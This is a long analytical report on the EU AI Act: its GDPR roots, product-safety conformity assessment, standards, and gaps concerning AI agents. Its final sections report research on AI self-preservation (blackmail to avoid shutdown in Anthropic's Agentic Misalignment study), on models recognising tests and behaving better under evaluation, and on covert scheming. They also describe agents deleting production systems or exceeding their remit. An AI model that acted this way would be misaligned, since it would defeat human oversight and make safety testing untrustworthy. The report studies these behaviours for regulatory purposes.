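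The rest of the provision reads more like product-safety law. A provider may not supply a system intended to make such material. It also may not supply one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent this, such as filtering the training data or blocking certain requests. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. So a general image generator can fall under the ban because of what it can produce, even if its provider advertises it for another purpose. This departs from the usual reliance on intended purpose.

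### What the data-protection authorities asked for

The EDPB and EDPS published their opinion on 18 June 2021, eight weeks after the Commission's proposal. They welcomed the risk-based approach but objected that the text hardly mentioned the people affected by AI, a gap they called a "blind spot". The table compares their main requests with the current law.

| Request in 2021 | What became law |
|---|---|
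| Ban automated recognition of people's faces and other features in public places, in any context | A ban on live biometric identification by the police, with exceptions such as searching for missing people |
| Ban all social scoring, including by companies | The ban covers companies, but only if the score leads to unjustified treatment or harm in an unrelated setting |
| Ban the use of biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation | Largely granted |
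| Ban emotion recognition, except for some health and research uses | A ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Ban police predictions of who will offend | A ban only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Require outside checks of high-risk systems | Providers check most Annex III systems themselves |
| Require proof of GDPR compliance, audited by an outsider, before CE marking | The provider declares that the system complies |
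| Make data-protection authorities the national AI supervisors | Member states choose, but need these or similarly independent authorities for policing, migration and justice |
| Give affected people rights and remedies | A right to explanation and a right to complain |

The two bodies got much of what they wanted on prohibitions, though rarely all of it. Lawmakers also added life and health insurance to the high-risk list after the two bodies pointed out that insurance premiums were missing, and a member state now chairs the European AI Board, a role the Commission had wanted for itself. They got less of what they wanted on supervision, which mostly followed the product-safety model. Their influence is hard to measure because many members of the European Parliament and civil-society groups were campaigning for the same bans.

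### "GDPR mimesis"

Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert, two law professors in Brussels, think the whole design of the AI Act draws on data protection. They introduced the phrase "GDPR mimesis" in *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* (European Law Blog, 2021), before the Commission had published its proposal. They were reacting to a European Parliament draft that included risk assessments and a "European Certificate of Ethical Compliance". A year later, they applied the idea to the Commission's text in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*.

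They propose a three-part test. To pass, a law must define roles like the GDPR's, in which a decision-maker affects passive individuals (definitional mimesis), contain similar principles and duties (substantive mimesis), and set up a similar system of national authorities and a European board (institutional mimesis). In their view, the draft AI Act passed. They compared the provider to the controller and the "user" to the data subject, and cited the registration of AI systems, the duty of foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, and the principle that companies are accountable for their own compliance.

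The definitional part of this argument is weak. In the 2021 draft, a "user" was an organisation that used an AI system in its work, which the final Act calls a deployer. If a bank uses an AI system to reject a borrower, the bank is the user and the borrower is the passive party. The EDPB and EDPS drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same text, that the user would in most cases be the controller. The final Act mentions "affected persons", but its list of definitions does not include the term.

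Some of the substantive evidence is ambiguous too. Papakonstantinou and De Hert count declarations of conformity as a GDPR feature, but product-safety law has long required them, and it has its own authorised representatives. They acknowledge the resemblance in a footnote, but reply that product law has no principle of accountability and nothing like the AI Board, which makes the institutional comparison their strongest. By their own rule, though, a law must pass every part of the test to count as mimesis, and the AI Act probably fails the first. The IAPP, whose members are privacy professionals and might be expected to emphasise the GDPR's influence, concluded in *EU Digital Laws* (2026) that the two laws rest on different regulatory logics.

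Papakonstantinou and De Hert also consider imitation a bad habit. They complain that a company may be a controller under one law, a data holder under another and a provider under a third, with overlapping duties in each role. This complaint is still valid, wherever the overlaps came from.

### What lawmakers did not copy

Most obviously, the AI Act leaves out the majority of the GDPR's individual rights. Someone badly affected by a high-risk AI system cannot use the Act to see their data, have it corrected or erased, or object to its use. The Act also gives them no right to compensation, unlike Article 82 of the GDPR. *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists the right to an explanation under Article 86 and the right to complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work but does not owe the complainant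 a decision.

Lawmakers saw little point in repeating the GDPR's rights in the AI Act, because the GDPR continues to apply whenever an AI system uses personal data. But Graux and colleagues note that it is unclear how companies should handle requests for access, correction or erasure once personal data have become part of a complex model.

The Act also lacks the GDPR's presumption that using personal data is forbidden unless the controller has a lawful ground. It lets companies use AI for almost anything, except the uses it lists as prohibited.

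### Ranking job applicants under both laws

Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 400 applications. It uses software from another company to rank them, and a recruiter interviews the top 20 applicants. The applicant ranked 212th hears nothing more.

Under the GDPR, the supermarket is the controller and the software company is usually its processor. The supermarket needs a lawful ground for using applicants' data, and consent is a poor one because applicants can hardly refuse. It must tell them what it does with their data and avoid collecting details irrelevant to the job. It almost certainly has to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) too. Applicants can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected.

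Whether Article 22 applies depends on how heavily the recruiter relies on the ranking. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. An applicant therefore has a good argument for human review if the recruiter never looks below the 20th name, but a much weaker one if the recruiter reads all 400 applications and treats the ranking as one factor among several.

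The AI Act's high-risk rules will add further duties once they apply, unless the exemption for systems already on the market covers this software. The tool counts as high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list, and it can't use the exception for minor tasks because it profiles people. Most of the new duties fall on the software company, which must examine its training data for bias, document the system, build in logs and human oversight, assess its own compliance and register the tool in an EU database. It may use data on ethnicity to test the rankings if it meets the conditions of Article 4a. The supermarket must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the tool, keep the logs and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The applicant can ask how the ranking affected their rejection, even if the recruiter read every application.

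A supermarket that uses AI software to hire staff does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because the Act requires private companies to do one only for certain uses, and hiring is not among them. A town council using the same software to fill a similar job would have to do one. This is odd, because rejection matters just as much to the applicant in either case.

The two laws complement each other fairly well here. The GDPR gives the applicant most of their rights, while the AI Act regulates the company that built the tool, which might otherwise have escaped scrutiny. Both laws work best when a particular applicant has a specific grievance.

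### Harm without a victim

Nathalie Smuha, the coordinator of the Commission's expert group, argued in a 2021 article, *Beyond the individual*, that European law on AI pays too little attention to harm that has no particular victim. Smuha distinguished harm to individuals or groups from harm to interests that all of society shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. If a political campaign uses AI to send millions of voters slightly misleading messages, each voter suffers little, but the election may no longer be fair, which is bad even for people who never received a message.

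A law that relies on individuals to defend their rights works poorly in such cases. People may not know that anything has happened, may have lost too little to make a complaint worthwhile, or may even have gained from it. Smuha therefore looked to environmental law, where authorities monitor pollution without waiting for someone to fall ill and campaigners can act on behalf of the public. In a related criticism, the EDPB and EDPS wrote in their opinion that parts of the proposal left out risks to groups and to society as a whole.

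Lawmakers addressed some of this criticism. Article 1 now names democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the things the Act protects, and AI intended to influence elections counts as high-risk. Deployers must consider groups of people in the FRIA, and AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* suggests they could consult representatives of those groups and independent experts. Anyone, including a campaign group, can complain to the authority if they have grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act, even if they are not a victim themselves.

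But the Act's central duty has changed less than its stated aims. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a danger to society counts only if they can describe it as a risk to one of these. The definition of systemic risk does include negative effects on "the society as a whole", but it applies only to general-purpose models.

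## What did product-safety law add, and where do the two traditions conflict?

The AI Act's duty to manage risks and most of its other requirements for providers of high-risk AI come from product-safety law. That law added a way to regulate a system's builder before anyone has used the system.

### An essay marker goes on sale

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply and a software company wants to sell schools a program that marks final-exam essays. The company first writes down the program's intended purpose: who should use it, for what, and under which conditions. The same language technology would not be high-risk in a spelling checker for office letters.

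The company then classifies the program under Article 6. Annex III lists systems that evaluate what students have learned, so the essay marker is high-risk. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the law on that product also requires an outside body to check it before sale, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. In both cases, the provider classifies the system. If it thinks an Annex III system poses no significant risk, it must record its reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them.

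The company must next manage risks under Article 9, throughout the program's life. It identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, such as a teacher accepting every mark without reading the essays. It must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give schools the information they need. It also tests the program against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. If the tests show that pupils who speak another language at home get lower marks than a teacher would give them, the company might retrain the program on more varied essays, or tell schools to have a teacher re-mark anything close to a fail. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the company is the first to judge whether it is.

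All this goes into a technical file, which describes how the program works, what data the company trained it on, how it performed in tests and how people can oversee it. The company must keep the file for ten years. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for its work, including design, testing and handling incidents.

The legal requirements are vague. Accuracy must be "appropriate", for example, and training data "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these terms into criteria that engineers can test. CEN and CENELEC write the standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, a company that follows a standard benefits from the same presumption of conformity as a toymaker. Authorities must assume that the company meets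 the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them must find its own way to prove that it complies. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same effect.

The company can now carry out the conformity assessment, which it does alone for an essay marker. According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), it checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical file, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the program in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software.

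After the sale, the company collects information on how the program performs in real schools, reports serious incidents and corrects any breach of the rules. The market surveillance authority can demand the technical file and order the program off the market. A substantial change to the program requires a new conformity assessment. Because some systems keep learning after they are sold, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

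### Who does the checking?

A notified body usually does the outside check. This is a testing organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to do such checks. The table shows when the Act requires an outside check.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
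| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in products such as cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery (Annex I, Section B) | Nobody under the AI Act; the product's own law applies |

Providers check their own systems in seven of the eight areas that lawmakers considered most sensitive, and can often do so in the eighth. Special rules apply when police, immigration and asylum authorities use biometric systems.

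Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe this as a hope that providers know best how to judge their systems' risks. They quote the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who contrasted the approach with the rules for medicines, where a public authority assesses a drug before anyone may sell it. The EU's usual reason for relying on manufacturers is that they know their own design and production best. That is probably true of AI developers too, but the company that knows the essay marker best also loses money if it finds a serious fault the week before launch.

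Under the part of Article 43 reproduced by Springlex, the Commission may extend outside checks to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do them.

Jacobs and colleagues see a different problem, which is that the AI Act relies on older laws to classify AI in regulated products. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside check, and legislators usually decided whether to require one by considering hazards such as electric shocks or crushed fingers. If they let manufacturers certify a product themselves, adding AI doesn't make it high-risk, however badly the AI could fail. The older procedures may also be poor at testing AI. Jacobs and colleagues might be expected to favour outside checks, since they work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises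 the organisations that carry them out.

### Who decides what counts as fair?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, soon after the Commission published its proposal, that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies. Suppose, for example, that the essay marker gives pupils with dyslexia slightly lower marks than experienced teachers do. Engineers can agree on how to measure the gap, but how large a gap the law should tolerate is a question about discrimination, and elected politicians and judges normally answer such questions. If the standard sets a limit, the committee that wrote it has largely made that decision, and if it sets only a method of measurement, each company chooses its own limit.

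The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Campaigners can take part in their work, but drafting a standard takes years of technical meetings, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity can.

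Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and soft standards within. They also warn that Europe may end up importing American and Chinese ideas of good practice, because other countries published AI standards before the EU did. The Commission reportedly left ETSI, the third European standards body, out of the work on the Act because of foreign influence there, which suggests it shared this concern.

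The Commission can guard against a weak standard by refusing to publish a reference to it, and the presumption of conformity can't make discrimination lawful. But Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will be as strict about rights as the EU's Court of Justice. The Court has twice struck down arrangements the Commission had accepted for sending personal data to the United States. And a court can correct a bad standard only if somebody brings a case.

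### An acceptable risk to a right

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) criticize the Act more generally, arguing that product safety and fundamental rights differ in structure and that a law which ignores the differences can fail at both. The abstract of another version of the article compares the Act to a medley, which is meant to combine the best parts of several songs but may do justice to none.

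Product safety usually deals with a type of product and its likely effects across everyone who uses it, whereas a fundamental right belongs to one person, who can object to unfair treatment even if the average result has improved. Suppose human examiners wrongly fail 40 pupils out of 10,000, two of them from a small ethnic minority, while an essay-marking program wrongly fails only 20, 15 of them from that minority. A safety engineer would call the drop in errors a clear improvement, but the program may well be discriminatory.

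Almada and Petit organise their argument around three themes from the study of law and technology. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Product law copes with this through standards that experts can update, but AI may have changed again by the time they finish writing one. Another is the regulatory lens. Lawmakers who think of AI as a product will look for defects in the product, but some harm comes from how it is used, for example when a school buys a decent essay marker and then abolishes appeals. Kaminski and Selbst similarly criticise lawmakers for treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes.

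The third theme is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep doing what they already know. An authority that has spent decades testing household appliances has inspectors who understand wiring, and it now has to decide whether an exam program treats minorities fairly. It may do that badly, or it may neglect appliance safety while it learns, so combining the two traditions could weaken both. Courts may not make up for this. Kaminski and Selbst think the Court of Justice will have a less clear role under the AI Act than under the GDPR because the Act gives individuals no right of redress, although courts might still let people rely on some of its provisions directly.

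### Too little weighing or too much?

Critics disagree about which tradition should give way. In the UCLA Law Review article *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue that the EU went wrong when it moved away from the GDPR's rights-based approach. Leufer works for the digital-rights group Access Now. Hidvegi used to work there and was a member of the expert group that wrote the Commission's ethics guidelines.

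The GDPR gives everyone rights over their personal data, whether or not the processing is dangerous, while most protection under the AI Act depends on whether lawmakers put the system in a high enough risk category. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue that this makes the Act less effective at protecting human rights. Their objection is weaker where the GDPR also applies, as it does for our pupils, whose essays and marks are personal data. But the GDPR does little to make the developer test its program before a school buys it.

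The law professor Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act isn't risk-based enough, because its fixed categories regulate some systems too strictly and others too lightly. A tool that removes duplicates from files can fall under Annex III simply because recruiters use it, and its provider must then show that it deserves an exemption. But a health app that gives bad advice may escape the high-risk rules if it is not legally a medical device. Ebers also criticises lawmakers for drawing up the categories with little evidence. The Commission itself admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

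Ebers also complains that the Act has no explicit analysis of benefits as well as risks. The EU's law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent", and it is unclear whether it allows the same trade-off for, say, a scanner that finds more tumours than any rival in a way nobody can explain.

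Ebers acknowledges support for the paper from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, but also criticises the Act for leaving out dangerous uses, so the argument isn't simply a plea for lighter rules. One advantage of a fixed list is that companies and the public can read it. If every system needed its own risk assessment before anyone knew which rules applied, the provider would probably carry out that assessment too. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because the list in Annex III was partly a political compromise.

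Ebers wants more weighing of costs and benefits, while many defenders of fundamental rights want less. Rights law already involves weighing, because courts regularly ask whether a limit on a right is necessary and proportionate. A legislature has to set out a limit on a Charter right in public, and a judge can hear the person affected. Under Article 9, the company that sells the essay marker does the weighing itself, and it can decide that a risk to pupils is acceptable in a file that no outsider may ever read.

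### The case for a product-safety law

Lawmakers still had good reasons to choose this model. One set of rules lets a company sell in 27 countries, and with a presumption of conformity it knows when it has done enough. Manufacturers of lifts and medical devices already know the procedure. Jacobs and colleagues note that the Commission wanted early on to avoid duplicate checks, and that the common template for product laws made this possible. For example, the maker of an AI-assisted scanner can add the AI requirements to an assessment it already has to undergo.

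The product model can also prevent harm that individual rights would only address afterwards. A pupil can appeal against a bad mark, but usually can't discover that the marking program lowers thousands of other pupils' marks for the same reason. The developer can discover this, and Article 9 requires it to look for such problems. For these problems, checks before sale improve on data-protection law alone.

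The procedure has been tried and tested on products, but no high-risk AI system has yet had to go through it under the Act. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues point out that the Act extends the EU's existing product-safety mechanisms to fundamental rights and to a technology used in many sectors. Those mechanisms have worked reasonably well for products where most people agree on what counts as harm, such as a toy that can choke a child, but people agree much less on what makes an exam program fair.

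### Why the rules are late

In the AI Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. They explained that standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and that many countries had not set up their national authorities or arrangements for conformity assessment in time. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also found slow work on standards and delays in setting up national enforcement bodies.

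The Act could legally have gone ahead without standards, because companies may prove compliance in other ways, but lawmakers concluded that this would cost too much. That supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's claim that the real rules get written in the standards. The new dates are fixed, so the high-risk rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

Kaminski and Selbst had warned that the Act might be "gutted", whether through standards, weak enforcement or amendment. The AI Omnibus does not go that far. The main requirements for high-risk systems survive, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. But lawmakers did make several changes for AI in regulated products:

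- Machinery moved to the part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- By August 2027, the Commission must identify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that companies need not meet both sets of requirements.
- Notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them too, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

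### What is a safety component?

The AI Omnibus also changed the definition of "safety component", which often determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. The original definition covered any component that "fulfils a safety function" without explaining what that meant, and lawmakers worried that it would cover too much. Under the new version, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for the convenience, efficiency or other non-safety aspects of a product does not count.

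In a lift, for instance, AI that detects a hand between the closing doors is a safety component, while AI that sends the nearest car to shorten the wait normally isn't. Whether the high-risk rules apply therefore depends more on how the provider describes its own product, which gives providers a reason to describe borderline features as conveniences.

Lawmakers limited the damage by keeping a second test that does not depend on the provider's description. AI also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, AI added to a hospital ventilator purely to save electricity is still a safety component if a fault in it could cut off a patient's air.

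## Why do autonomy, deception and loss of control fit badly into the high-risk rules?

An AI agent may do something its maker never described, whereas a lift or an essay-marking system either does its intended job or does it badly. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each duty belongs to an identifiable company or person. Agents make all three assumptions less certain. The difficulty is greatest in the high-risk rules, which regulate finished systems and barely touch the models inside them.

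### What the rules take for granted

Lawmakers built five assumptions into these rules, mostly without stating them. The first is that a system has a known purpose, on which its classification under Article 6 largely depends. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission asks providers for a description of that purpose that leaves "no ambiguity". This is easy for a system that marks essays, but harder for one that customers buy because they can ask it for almost anything.

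Article 9 also requires the provider to identify in advance "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", as quoted by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) doubts that this always works, arguing that some AI presents deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate how likely a bad outcome is or how bad it would be.

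A small experiment shows why the behaviour of autonomous systems is hard to predict. In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. A careful provider could have predicted the bad prices, but could hardly have predicted that Claude would offer to deliver products in person.

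The harm must also affect people, or at least damage property. Article 9 concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, and the fundamental rights impact assessment covers which groups of people might suffer. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method in which assessors list the situations where people will use the system, then check which legal duties it might breach and which rights it might damage in each. That is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but an agent creates many of its own situations as it works.

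Incident reporting follows the same pattern. Under Article 3, an incident is serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If an agent switches off its own logging and an engineer notices before any such harm occurs, the provider probably has nothing to report.

Article 14 adds a person who makes the decisions or can at least step in. Articles 9 and 15 depend on tests that predict behaviour in use. The provider states the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. Tests can fail to predict behaviour even when the system deceives no one. Anthropic later repeated its vending experiment with better models and more supervision, and the results in its own offices improved a lot. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away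 a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

### An agent that runs the cloud

Suppose an online shoe shop buys an AI agent to run its cloud systems, the rented computers that hold its website, orders and customer records. The agent starts and shuts down servers, installs updates, moves databases and decides which employees can open which files. It does most of this at night, when nobody is watching. The provider describes it as a tool that keeps the shop's systems fast, secure and cheap.

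In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a similar failure that has already happened. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment (the version of a system that customers use). Amazon blamed badly set access permissions rather than the AI. That may well be right, but it also shows how much depends on the permissions a company gives its agent.

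The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the high-risk requirements cover an agent only if it meets the ordinary test for a high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The shop's agent is not part of a regulated product, so only Annex III could make it high-risk. The closest entry in that annex is critical infrastructure.

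According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft sets three conditions for that entry. The system must be a safety component, it must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic or a utility, and the organisation using it must officially be a "critical entity" under another EU law. The shoe shop is not one. A large cloud company might be, but its agent would usually still fall outside the entry, because the Commission excludes tools that optimise performance or cost and tools used only for cybersecurity.

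The European Commission counts AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises the network or predicts its load. An agent that could erase all the data in the centre therefore normally does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, while the AI that controls the fire alarms must meet all of them.

The Commission published this non-binding draft in May 2026. Two months later, when the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component, they also excluded AI intended solely for automation or performance optimisation, which is close to what the shop's agent does.

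An agent can still count as a safety component because of the consequences if it failed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the May draft applied this test to dangers to health, safety or property, whatever the system's purpose. An agent that ran the servers behind a city's traffic lights might therefore qualify. The shoe shop's agent would not, even if lost customer records counted as damaged property, because the shop is not a critical entity.

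An agent can also fall under the high-risk rules if its provider sells it as able to do any office job. The Commission would treat it as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the advertising suggests otherwise. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats agents with linked actions as one system where they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the rules by dividing recruitment among five agents.

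This closes an obvious loophole, and Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarity. But it covers only the uses already listed in Annex III. An agent could become high-risk because somebody might use it to screen job applicants, but not because it might delete a database. A provider that consistently describes its agent as a tool for cloud maintenance stays outside the high-risk rules.

The agent may not stay within that description. Suppose the shop asks it to reduce spending on software licences, and it reads through the activity logs, works out which employees seem least productive and closes their accounts. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, but here the agent chose the method and neither company changed anything. An authority could argue that the shop adopted the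 new use by letting it continue, or that the provider should have prevented it. Article 25 does not settle this, because it deals with changes made by distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties.

### What is left for the shoe shop?

A few of the Act's rules for systems apply to the shop's agent anyway. It must not manipulate people in harmful ways, and the Commission thinks complying with this ban may require safeguards in the agent's design. The transparency rules apply if the agent deals with people or generates content. According to Adam Leon Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a commentary for providers, those rules also protect outsiders, such as a supplier who receives an email from the agent. Staff also need some support with AI literacy.

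Nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment for the agent, manage its risks under Article 9 or make human oversight possible under Article 14, even if the agent becomes more capable. In its general answers on the Act, the European Commission says that the evolution of a system in principle has no legal implications, though providers of high-risk systems should plan for it.

Other EU laws still apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a paper with the same title as Smith's commentary, lists several, including the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, and the revised Product Liability Directive. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, several of these laws could apply to the shop. But they mainly concern data, security and compensation for defects, so they are a poor substitute for checking whether an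 agent does what people think it is doing.

Some duties may also fall on the developer of the underlying model. Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a non-profit, presented its 2025 report on agents in the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. The report describes an agent as a general-purpose model plus "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and take actions. It concludes that everyone in the supply chain shares responsibility, but that model developers have a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources.

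This is reasonable when the fault lies in the model, but the model's developer does not know which databases the shoe shop has let the agent access. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that some risks arise only once a model is running with particular tools in a particular setting, so nobody can fully manage them before deployment.

### If the agent were high-risk

Suppose the agent instead works for a power company that does count as a critical entity, in 2028, when the rules for Annex III will apply. It looks for anomalies in electricity grid data and helps decide when to shut down part of the network. The Commission's draft treats this kind of monitoring as high-risk.

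The provider must now manage risks throughout the agent's life, using data from real use as well as its own tests. Gardhouse and colleagues think this suits agents better than a single check before sale, but they object that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They give the example of pricing software at German petrol stations, which raised profit margins at drivers' expense when rival stations used it, though each program might have passed a test on its own.

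The limit in Article 9 matters less for the power company, because the agent's provider can design it to give only certain commands and to require a person's approval for the dangerous ones. The limit is more serious when several companies' agents interact, because no single provider controls the result. The power company decides what the agent can access, but it mostly has to follow instructions, monitor the agent and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues think these duties are too light for the party that perhaps has the most control.

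Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and consistent performance. Accuracy is easy to define for a system that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. But there may be no single correct way to keep a grid stable at the lowest cost, just as there is none to share out scarce public housing, an example from Gardhouse and colleagues. Robustness fits better, because it concerns how a system copes with errors and changing conditions. However, the Act mainly addresses technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the remedy. A backup helps when a server crashes, but not when the agent is working perfectly and has found a bad way to reach its goal.

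The human oversight requirement is even harder to apply to agents. Article 14 requires measures that match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so lawmakers did consider autonomy here. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. This works well for a recommendation, such as a low mark for an essay. But an agent's output may be an action that has already happened, such as deleting a database, which a person can no longer disregard. Smith argues that checking afterwards can be insufficient for irreversible actions, such as executing a payment or changing a live database.

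Lawmakers were able to require approval beforehand, and did so for one use. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on the match until at least two competent people have confirmed it, though police, border and asylum authorities may be exempt. The Act has no similar rule for an AI system that shuts down part of a power grid.

### Lying to the customer and lying to the tester

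The Act does contain rules on deception. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a chatbot that persuades a lonely man to empty his savings account. Article 50 sets transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic content and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes.

The AI Act's rules on deception protect people who talk to a system or whom its user tries to fool, but a model can also mislead the engineers who test it. Article 50 doesn't help them, because it requires telling people that they are dealing with a machine, which the engineers already know. Article 5 might just cover them, because it protects any "person" and applies even when distorting someone's behaviour is an effect of the technique rather than its objective. Suppose a model hides a dangerous fault,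 an engineer approves it and someone dies. An authority could try to argue that the model deceived the engineer into a harmful decision, but it would then have to accuse the provider of supplying a deceptive system even though the provider itself had been deceived.

More seriously, such a model can undermine the conformity assessment. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the assessment's conclusion could be wrong even if every number in the technical file is accurate. The provider could sign the declaration of conformity in good faith, and a second examiner who repeated the same tests would not help much.

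Product regulators have faced something like this before. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. The EU's response included tests on real roads. But people at Volkswagen had written the software, and investigators could find them, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

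Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work. Gardhouse and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents behave differently when they expect monitoring. That goes a little too far, because the study measured only whether models could recognise tests.

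Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how models behave when given a goal and access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that managers planned to shut the model down, and they also contained compromising personal information. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. When the researchers told Claude to consider first whether the situation was a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

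The scenario was artificial and left the model few other ways to protect its goal, so the 96% does not show how often agents blackmail people in real offices. The difference between the last two figures matters more here, though it also needs some caution, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

To reduce covert misconduct, such as lying or secretly breaking instructions, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's models to reason about rules against it. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, they also showed that models acted covertly less often when aware of being tested, and they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

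These experiments used models that are now more than a year old, but later findings are not reassuring. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

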